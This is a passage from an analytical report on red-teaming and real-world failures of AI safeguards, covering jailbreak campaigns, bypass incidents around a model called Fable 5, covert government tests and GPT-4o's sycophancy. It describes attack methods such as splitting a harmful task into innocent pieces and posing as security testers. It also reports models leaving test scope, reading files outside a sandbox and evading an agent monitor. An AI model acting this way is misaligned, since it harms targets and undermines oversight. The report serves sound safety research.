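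10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan ran its automated attacker on 24 scenarios with a flawed code file. The attacker got Fable to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to write a working exploit. Gray Swan also ran the attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and it extracted useful information on only two, both dual-use. By the rule of three, its failure on all 100 harmful queries is compatible with a success rate of up to 3%.

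These results also depend on what Anthropic allowed at the time. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a task that Fable 5's classifiers blocked more often. The same answer could therefore count as a break in June and as permitted help in September. The number of breaks can be compared between two models only if testers apply the same policy to both.

### The launch tests of Fable 5

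Fable 5 had a larger and more varied test campaign in June. Many of the testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards rather than Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Main target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two narrow ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
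| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Partial success, testing unfinished |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One exploit and some simpler breaks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress. According to the findings it gave Anthropic, its red team developed a jailbreak in a few hours that drew answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row as an agent. It could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and it was still working on the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

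Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single questions about hacking, and Fable 5 complied with none. The institute and this partner probably used different questions, but the gap between known and adapted attacks matches the one in controlled experiments.

Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's result is only just consistent with that. The institute cautioned that the time and effort it spent were not a measure of how robust the safeguards were, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks within a compressed testing period.

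### Expert hours as a measure

Testers often state their effort in expert hours. This is usually more informative than a count of prompts, since a program can send thousands of prompts and a person can spend an afternoon on one. The rule of three works for hours too, if breaks occur independently at a constant rate. After 1,000 hours without a break, the 95% upper bound on the break rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.003 breaks per hour.

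Suppose a million people use the product after release, and one in 1,000 of them spends 20 hours trying to break it. If these attackers are as skilled as the testers, they could find up to 60 breaks on average in their combined 20,000 hours without contradicting the clean test. If the true rate were a tenth of the bound, they would still find about six on average, and the chance of finding none would be 0.25%.

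The assumption of equal skill could be wrong in either direction. Most users know far less about jailbreaking than a professional red teamer, but a few have more time, better tools or a stronger motive. It also matters how the hours are divided. A hundred people who each spend one hour will mostly try the same obvious ideas, while one person who spends 100 hours can build on earlier progress, as the institute's team did over two days.

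For Fable 5, Anthropic announced that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in "over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, Anthropic estimated the hours from roughly 100,000 attempts in the public bounty, which were on Opus 4.8. That works out at 36 seconds per attempt. If each of the 2,000 private submissions on Fable 5 took as long, people spent only about 20 hours testing that model. Twenty hours without a universal jailbreak give an upper bound of 0.15 jailbreaks an hour, which is 50 times weaker than the bound from 1,000 hours.

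The hours participants spent attacking Opus 4.8 still provide some evidence, because the two models used the same classifier and probes trained on the same data. But Anthropic acknowledges that the defences were not identical. Participants also could not use automated tools through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, while Anthropic's own attacker could do both. A real attacker might therefore get more done in an hour than a participant could.

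### A closed test followed by a public one

In 2025, Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers, a system for blocking dangerous requests. In the first stage, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten questions, and nobody found one.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

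The two stages used different versions of the filter. The first version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper and more permissive one for the public challenge. The questions and rules also changed. Readers therefore can't separate the effect of a larger crowd from that of a weaker filter.

Even if the system had been identical, though, a break in the second stage would have been unsurprising. After 3,000 hours without a break, the upper bound on the rate is 0.001 breaks an hour, so another 3,700 hours could have produced up to 3.7 breaks on average.

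### How much effort a break takes

Testers can compare how long systems take to break, even if every system eventually does. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, a roughly 40-fold rise. The attack on the earlier system used a publicly known weakness and worked on 98% of requests, while the attack on the later one was new and complex and worked on 89%.

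The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one, so the extra hours probably do stop some attackers.

The 40-fold figure compares a single break of each system, and luck affects how long any one break takes. If the two systems were equally hard to break, with the same constant chance of failing each hour, one would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about one comparison in 21. The second system was therefore probably harder to break, but how much harder is quite uncertain.

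The figure also doesn't apply to safeguards in general. Among recent models, the institute found that the time needed for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse differed about tenfold between two providers. On one model, that jailbreak took five hours, while a jailbreak for a different kind of misuse took 10 minutes. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model.

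More capable models were not much better defended. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, makes the same argument from its results in *State of Jailbreaks*.

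### OpenAI's campaigns in 2026

The institute's experts also broke the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including multi-turn agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Developing it took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

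OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute had broken an earlier version, but it could not verify that the final fixes worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Testing a fix requires a new attack, which is easy to skip when the release date is close.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. It reran the jailbreaks it had found in earlier campaigns to make sure none worked, and launched a new round of testing with its latest automated attackers.

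Because training against known attacks may not protect against new ones, OpenAI kept some attackers out of Astra's training and used them only for testing. They wrote half the prompts in each static jailbreak test, and the multi-turn test also used attackers that Astra had not trained against. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test. Testing with unfamiliar attackers gives better evidence than testing with familiar ones, but OpenAI built the held-out attackers too, so they may miss the same weaknesses that OpenAI does.

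OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Anthropic likewise wants any remaining jailbreaks to require enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. By this standard, a campaign succeeds if breaks take a long time, so what happens after the first break matters much more.

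### What campaigns find

Besides jailbreaks, campaigns often reveal gaps in what the safeguards cover. ALICE, another company that tested Fable 5's defences, could not complete any of its assigned tasks but found that the classifiers blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. The AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

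Coverage can also differ between products built on the same model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 60% of them through the programming interface, without standing instructions, and in 94% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. The difference is larger than the margins of error, which are 14 and 7 percentage points. A company that builds an app on the model doesn't automatically get those instructions, so a test of Claude.ai could make that app look much safer than it is.

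OpenAI's monitoring also varies between products. The company monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user asked for, and can pause a conversation when it detects one. This monitor doesn't run in one of OpenAI's APIs. In another, some requests can't be linked to each other, so the monitor can't follow a whole session or pause it automatically.

A safeguard may also act too late. In a test of offensive hacking without any jailbreak, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns. A developer would need to know how much useful work the model had done by then, which the count of flagged sessions doesn't measure.

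Campaigns also measure false positives. At Fable 5's launch, the safeguards diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes many people who never mention biology or security, so the rate for a biologist would be much higher. Anthropic reports far fewer blocks on defensive coding for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, but still more than for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's own biology tests show the same trade-off that SecureBio found between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, with refusals of benign requests rising from 1.1% to 2.2%.

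### When safeguards interact

Some problems appear only when testers attack several parts of a product together. In a few tests of Fable 5's underlying model, Anthropic found that summaries of the model's reasoning contained sensitive details that the final answer correctly withheld. Testers who graded only the answers would have passed those conversations.

When Fable blocks a request, the fallback to Opus 4.8 spares the user an outright refusal, which makes strict safeguards more tolerable. But Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8, under its default safeguards, to complete 57% of the hacking tasks, so the fallback may send blocked users to a model that is easier to jailbreak.

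Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, which they can use anyway. This seems right when Opus does all the work, but it is less certain when a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, because Opus could continue from something Fable had already written. In four of the Trajectory Labs sessions against Fable 5.1, a weaker model turned partial work into an exploit, although the testers brought in that model themselves.

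For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic tested the model on offensive tasks in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, and it made no progress. That is the right way to test whether the classifiers detect such tasks. To learn what an attacker could get from the product, testers would also have to attack it with the fallback switched on.

### What outside testers get

Outside testers depend on the developer for access to a model, and they need different versions to test its abilities and its safeguards. For Astra, SecureBio received a version trained not to refuse and two versions with safeguards. For Fable 5's underlying model, the UK institute tested hacking ability on early versions and then separately attacked the final safeguards.

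Testers often have little time before a release. 10a Labs had about 20 hours with Fable 5's defences, and the institute was still testing when the model came out. One alternative is to run testing as a continuing project that isn't tied to a single launch, as the institute began doing in May 2025 when it started attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. This gives testers time to develop slower attacks, though some of their findings will come after the public has the product.

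Some researchers get much deeper access than ordinary customers do. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that two researchers with such access had found several ways an AI agent could avoid the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

Testing capable models has also become riskier. In August 2026 the institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine hacking test. There were 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. During external testing, Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, used a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

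OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities partly by recommending security controls to outside testers for higher-risk work. These controls are sensible, but they cost money and require expertise, which could leave fewer organisations able to run independent tests.

Testers also differ in how much they can publish. Developers usually summarize contracted companies' results in a paragraph or two of their own system cards. The UK institute publishes under its own name but sometimes leaves out which system it tested. For example, its 40-fold comparison is between "Model A" and "Model B". When the institute's team showed reporters how it extracted a recipe for a lethal mixture from a chatbot, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This secrecy protects the public while a weakness is unfixed, but it also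 prevents customers from avoiding the weaker product.

### Legal requirements and independence

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. It also asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and find none.

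California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any.

Neither set of rules settles how independent outside testers are. The developer normally chooses the testers, pays them and decides what they may attack. Even when a government body does the testing, the developer controls part of the setup. For example, OpenAI provided the harmful queries that the UK institute used to test GPT-5.5.

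Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' own access programmes cannot replace independent research, partly because those programmes are not free of corporate interests. Researchers outside the programmes risk losing their accounts or facing legal action for attacks that break a service's terms of use. The paper proposes that developers promise not to punish good-faith research.

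However, a tester who works closely with the developer can attack a product before release, see which layer blocked a request and help fix what fails. The dozens of biosecurity vulnerabilities that the institute reported came from this kind of work. An independent researcher with an ordinary account would probably have found fewer of them, and later.

Who decides what counts as a break may matter more than payment. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, and Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, decided which, if any, counted. Anthropic explained its decision in enough detail for readers to question it, but they would need the transcripts to check it. A developer could keep the benefits of close cooperation without making this decision itself, for example by agreeing on the criteria before the test and having a third party apply them.

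## Bypasses of safeguards found after release

Developers choose when pre-release testing ends, but attacks continue for as long as people can use the product. Testers found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 before its launch. Three days after launch, Anthropic switched the model off because of a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported.

### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

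Within about two days, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information. It said Pliny had gotten the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks.

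The two sides disagreed partly because they defined "jailbreak" differently. In the usual sense, Pliny had jailbroken one layer, the model's refusals. Anthropic used the word to mean a bypass that defeats the whole system and gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Both claims could be true, because one layer can fail while the system as a whole still works.

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, had meanwhile run its catalogue of known jailbreaks against the new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on launch day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum.

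This result is compatible with the pre-release test, in which 30 public jailbreaks all failed, if the 11 jailbreaks worked on subjects that the classifiers don't cover. The pre-release test asked only about hacking, and Hall doesn't say what the 11 jailbreaks unlocked. The fall from 130 to 11 probably overstates the newer model's improvement somewhat, since a catalogue of known jailbreaks is a static test.

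### Amazon's report and the export controls

The Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The technique took no special skill. Fortune (2026) describes it as a request of three simple words, the kind programmers make every day.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

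Accounts differ on what happened in the hours before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government acted reluctantly, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Politico reported that Amodei had argued to officials that the bypass was narrow.

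According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

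The concern seemed reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that only the safeguards keep Fable 5 users from those abilities. A bypass that anyone could type in a few seconds would be alarming if it gave users access to them, and officials deciding within days could not easily tell whether it did.

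### Whether the bypass unlocked anything dangerous

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had only enabled routine defensive work.

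Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounty programmes, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She agreed that the technique was easy, but said the researchers had asked what any normal defender would ask. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she thought the government had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified. Techzine reports her view that no jailbreak had occurred. It also reports that more than a hundred security experts wanted the ban lifted. Moussouris said she was the only outside expert who had read the report. If so, the other signatories were relying on her account, Anthropic's account, or general principles about defensive research.

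Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs Amazon obtained gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the limits of what the technique could obtain. The tests Anthropic describes reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, and those flaws may have been easy to find. A tester could settle the question by trying the technique on software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find.

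The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so users could not judge how much the extra protection would interfere with their work.

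The 99% figure also comes from a static test, since it covers the specific technique in the report. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and rewording the request might raise the success rate. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, where researchers can submit further bypasses.

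Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the ban. If its researchers thought that highly of the old safeguards, their assessment was hard to reconcile with the department's order. But Anthropic reports only this two-word verdict, without describing the tests, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a gap that is easy to exploit.

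### What the earlier tests had missed

Retraining the classifier looks at least as much like setting a stricter threshold as like repairing a weak classifier. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards block out of caution. The launch classifier let it through, and the retrained one stops it only by also blocking more ordinary debugging. Anthropic could have chosen the stricter threshold at launch if it had known about the technique and thought it worth blocking.

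The unclear line between defensive and offensive work also helps explain these bypasses. A model has to find the flaws in code before it can fix them, and a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block. It classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and finding ones that other widely available models cannot easily find as high-risk. The classifiers should block the high-risk work.

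It is sensible to judge harm by whether another model could have found the same flaw, but a classifier would have trouble applying that standard because the answer isn't in the text of the conversation. The answer can also change when a competitor releases a better model.

Amazon's exploit demonstration is harder to explain this way, because the same list puts exploit development in the high-risk group and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic considers the demonstration harmless because every model it tried could write an exploit, and it is probably right about the harm. But under the policy as written, the safeguards seem to have missed something they were meant to stop.

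The launch tests were poorly suited to finding any of this because they mostly checked whether an attacker could complete an offensive task or unlock a whole class of them. A tester who asked for a repair and got back some flaws might not have counted that as a bypass. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 now permits part of what led to the June suspension.

The lack of an agreed way to grade findings probably did the most damage. Moussouris read the report and concluded that it showed no jailbreak, while the Commerce Department saw a reason to restrict the model within hours. More testing before release would not have resolved that disagreement.

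The UK AI Security Institute's testers sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, which sounds more serious than finding flaws in code. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, meaning they reached only into the safety margin or sometimes into ambiguously harmful behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's description. Perhaps the steps were simple enough for any model to perform, but Anthropic would need to confirm that.

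### A scale for grading jailbreaks

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for such findings, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

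| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
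| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models rather than the hacking skill involved in capability gain, so a jailbreak can greatly help a hacker and still be very hard to use.

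Assessors score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and record CJS-0, however easy the technique is. Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total to a level. They can then raise that level but cannot lower it. They might raise it because one output was dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

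Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how capability gain depends on what other tools can already do. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it would have given an attacker something new. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the level is CJS-0, since every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

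The Amazon finding would apparently be a CJS-0 under this rule, because eight other models could write the exploit demonstration, so the capability gain is about zero and the scoring stops. The government's concerns would not affect the result. A three-word request would presumably score near the top for ease and discoverability, but those scores count only if the capability gain is at least one. The dispute over Fable 5 therefore depends entirely on whether the capability gain is scored as zero or one, which the draft leaves to judgement.

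Anthropic also drafted the scale after the June case and with that case in mind, so it's no surprise that the scale supports Anthropic's reading of it. The underlying principle is still good. A bypass that yields only what an attacker can get for free doesn't justify withdrawing a model from everyone who uses it for defence.

The moving baseline is a bigger problem. Suppose three developers release models whose safeguards fail in the same way. Each can score its own jailbreak at zero because the other two models offer the same capability, although together the three developers have made that capability available to everyone. Over time, increasingly powerful jailbreaks could receive lower scores simply because safeguards were failing across the industry. An assessor could guard against this by also recording what the jailbroken model can do in absolute terms.

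### Covert tests of four chatbots

Fable 5's testers mostly worked with the developer's knowledge. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone plan a feasible attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO tested two of them on planning a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two on planning an attack on the electrical grid.

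GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with existing prompts, some from academic studies, and all four chatbots refused. The investigators then improvised, adapting each message to the last reply (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*). They had planned to give up on any platform that produced nothing useful in 24 working hours, but each produced something useful in less than half that time. GAO says it used common techniques to get around the refusals.

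Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adapted attacks in research defences that GAO found in finished products, which ran whatever safeguard layers each company had chosen.

The investigators checked the plans with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested places. They did not build or attack anything, so they could not verify every step. GAO calls a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, but this does not mean the attack would succeed.

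It is less clear how well the result generalises. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that investigators tested each platform only once. If such an attempt worked only 47% of the time, all four attempts would still succeed in about one set of tests in 20. For any single platform, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. GAO assigned the scenarios at random and did not publish which platform gave which result, so nobody can use the tests to rank the companies.

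The tests were also about half a year old when their results were published. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and GAO released the report on November 18. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the tests. GAO would have to repeat the tests to find out how much the changes helped.

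GAO also concedes that the information was not new. The chatbots assembled it into a plan within hours, which GAO thinks would have taken a person weeks or months. That estimate corresponds to capability gain on Anthropic's scale and matters more than the four successes. A good test would have a second group plan the same attacks with only a search engine.

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. An evaluation that grades answers one at a time would have given ChatGPT a very good score. The three bad answers may have contained everything that mattered, or the investigators may have built much of the plan from answers that were acceptable on their own. In the second case, better refusals would not have stopped them.

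### An attack in innocent-looking pieces

Some real attackers have exploited the same weakness. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

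The human attackers chose the targets, and a program they had written divided each operation into small technical jobs and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The program kept track of how the jobs fitted together outside the model, so Claude never saw the whole operation. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

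With this arrangement, Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. People intervened mainly to approve major steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public, so the attackers had to check its results.

Refusal training and classifiers that read one conversation at a time are not well suited to stopping a harmful task split into pieces, because the harm comes from combining them. The 2025 attackers succeeded with splitting, at least for a while. At its peak their campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Trajectory Labs later used splitting against Fable 5.1, with results that Anthropic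 disputes.

Account monitoring therefore detected the group, but only after some of the break-ins had happened. A group that had spread the same jobs over many weeks and accounts might have taken much longer to find.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports its use by every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now automates much of what the 2025 group had to build itself.

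Two cases in that report also show how attackers get round safeguards based on identity. In one, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Any check on the account would have found a legitimate customer. In the other, an extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. He may well have had a record of genuine security research, which is a natural thing to ask for before giving someone wider access to a model.

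### The bypasses nobody reports

All these cases are known because somebody had a reason to report them or left traces that others noticed. Pliny, 0DIN and GAO announced their results, Amazon went to the government, and the spies of 2025 were conspicuous. An attacker who finds a bypass and uses it sparingly has good reason to keep quiet, so the known cases are a biased sample.

A made-up example illustrates how large the bias can be. Suppose people find 100 bypasses of a system in a year. Researchers find 40 and report 90% of them, while criminals find the other 60, and the developer detects 20% of those.

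| | Found | Become known | Stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| By researchers | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| By criminals | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 52 |

Researchers account for 75% of the publicly known bypasses but only 40% of all bypasses, and criminals hold 48 of the 52 that remain unknown. Anyone judging the system by its public record would wrongly conclude that most bypasses come from researchers.

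The developer's own records have the same weakness, because they cover only the misuse that its safeguards and investigators caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. If undetected attackers behave differently, the update will make the classifiers better at catching the kind of attacker Anthropic already catches.

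The same caution applies to Anthropic's September report, which found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos models except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Strong safeguards may well be the reason, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the months covered. An attack that got past the classifiers might also have got past the people looking for misuse, especially if they use the classifiers to decide where to look. The review of recent usage that Anthropic cited when it rejected Pliny's claim could have missed attacks in the same way.

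The bias can also make a system look less safe than it is. Some public claims turn out to be overstated when examined, and Anthropic describes the cases in its misuse reports as the most notable rather than typical. A reader of the headlines could easily overestimate how often serious misuse happens and underestimate how many bypasses exist.

Some misuse comes to light only after people are hurt. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. In such cases, investigators may find a failure that monitoring had missed, but only if the attack takes place and they examine the attacker's conversations.

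The two-team method for counting software flaws would underestimate the number of bypasses if used to compare outside reports with the developer's own detections, because hard-to-notice techniques would tend to be missing from both lists.

Covert tests measure the gap better because the testers know how many attacks they made. GAO's tests worked this way almost by accident. All four chatbots refused or otherwise reacted at some point, but only one company is reported to have suspended the account for its activity, after the testing was over. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether that was a safeguard or an error.

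Four accounts are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but a larger exercise could provide enough data. If testers ran 50 covert misuse campaigns and the developer caught 10, its detection rate would be about 20%. If it also caught 40 real campaigns in the same period, that rate would suggest a total of about 200 real campaigns. Like estimates based on planted bugs, this one assumes that real campaigns are as easy to catch as test campaigns. Experienced criminals are probably harder to catch than auditors posing as beginners, so the true number would be higher.

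## Failures after release that need no attacker

Safeguards also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. Most users just want help, but there are so many of them, with such varied needs, that they run into problems the testers never saw.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

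OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests and why they did not stop the launch:

| Test | What it showed | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reported problem | They mostly covered malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health |
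| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model felt slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It mainly measured whether users liked the model |

The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A flattering model does well on all of these, so a larger trial would probably have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong conclusion. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, so OpenAI was using user approval both to train the model and to test it.

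The trial may also have been too short. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short trial could miss the harm to someone who enjoys agreeable answers at first but is worse off after a month of them.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of this work had led to a test that could block a release. The only real warning came from testers who thought the model felt off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because its metrics looked good.

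That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Experienced testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens. The company has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

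### Long conversations

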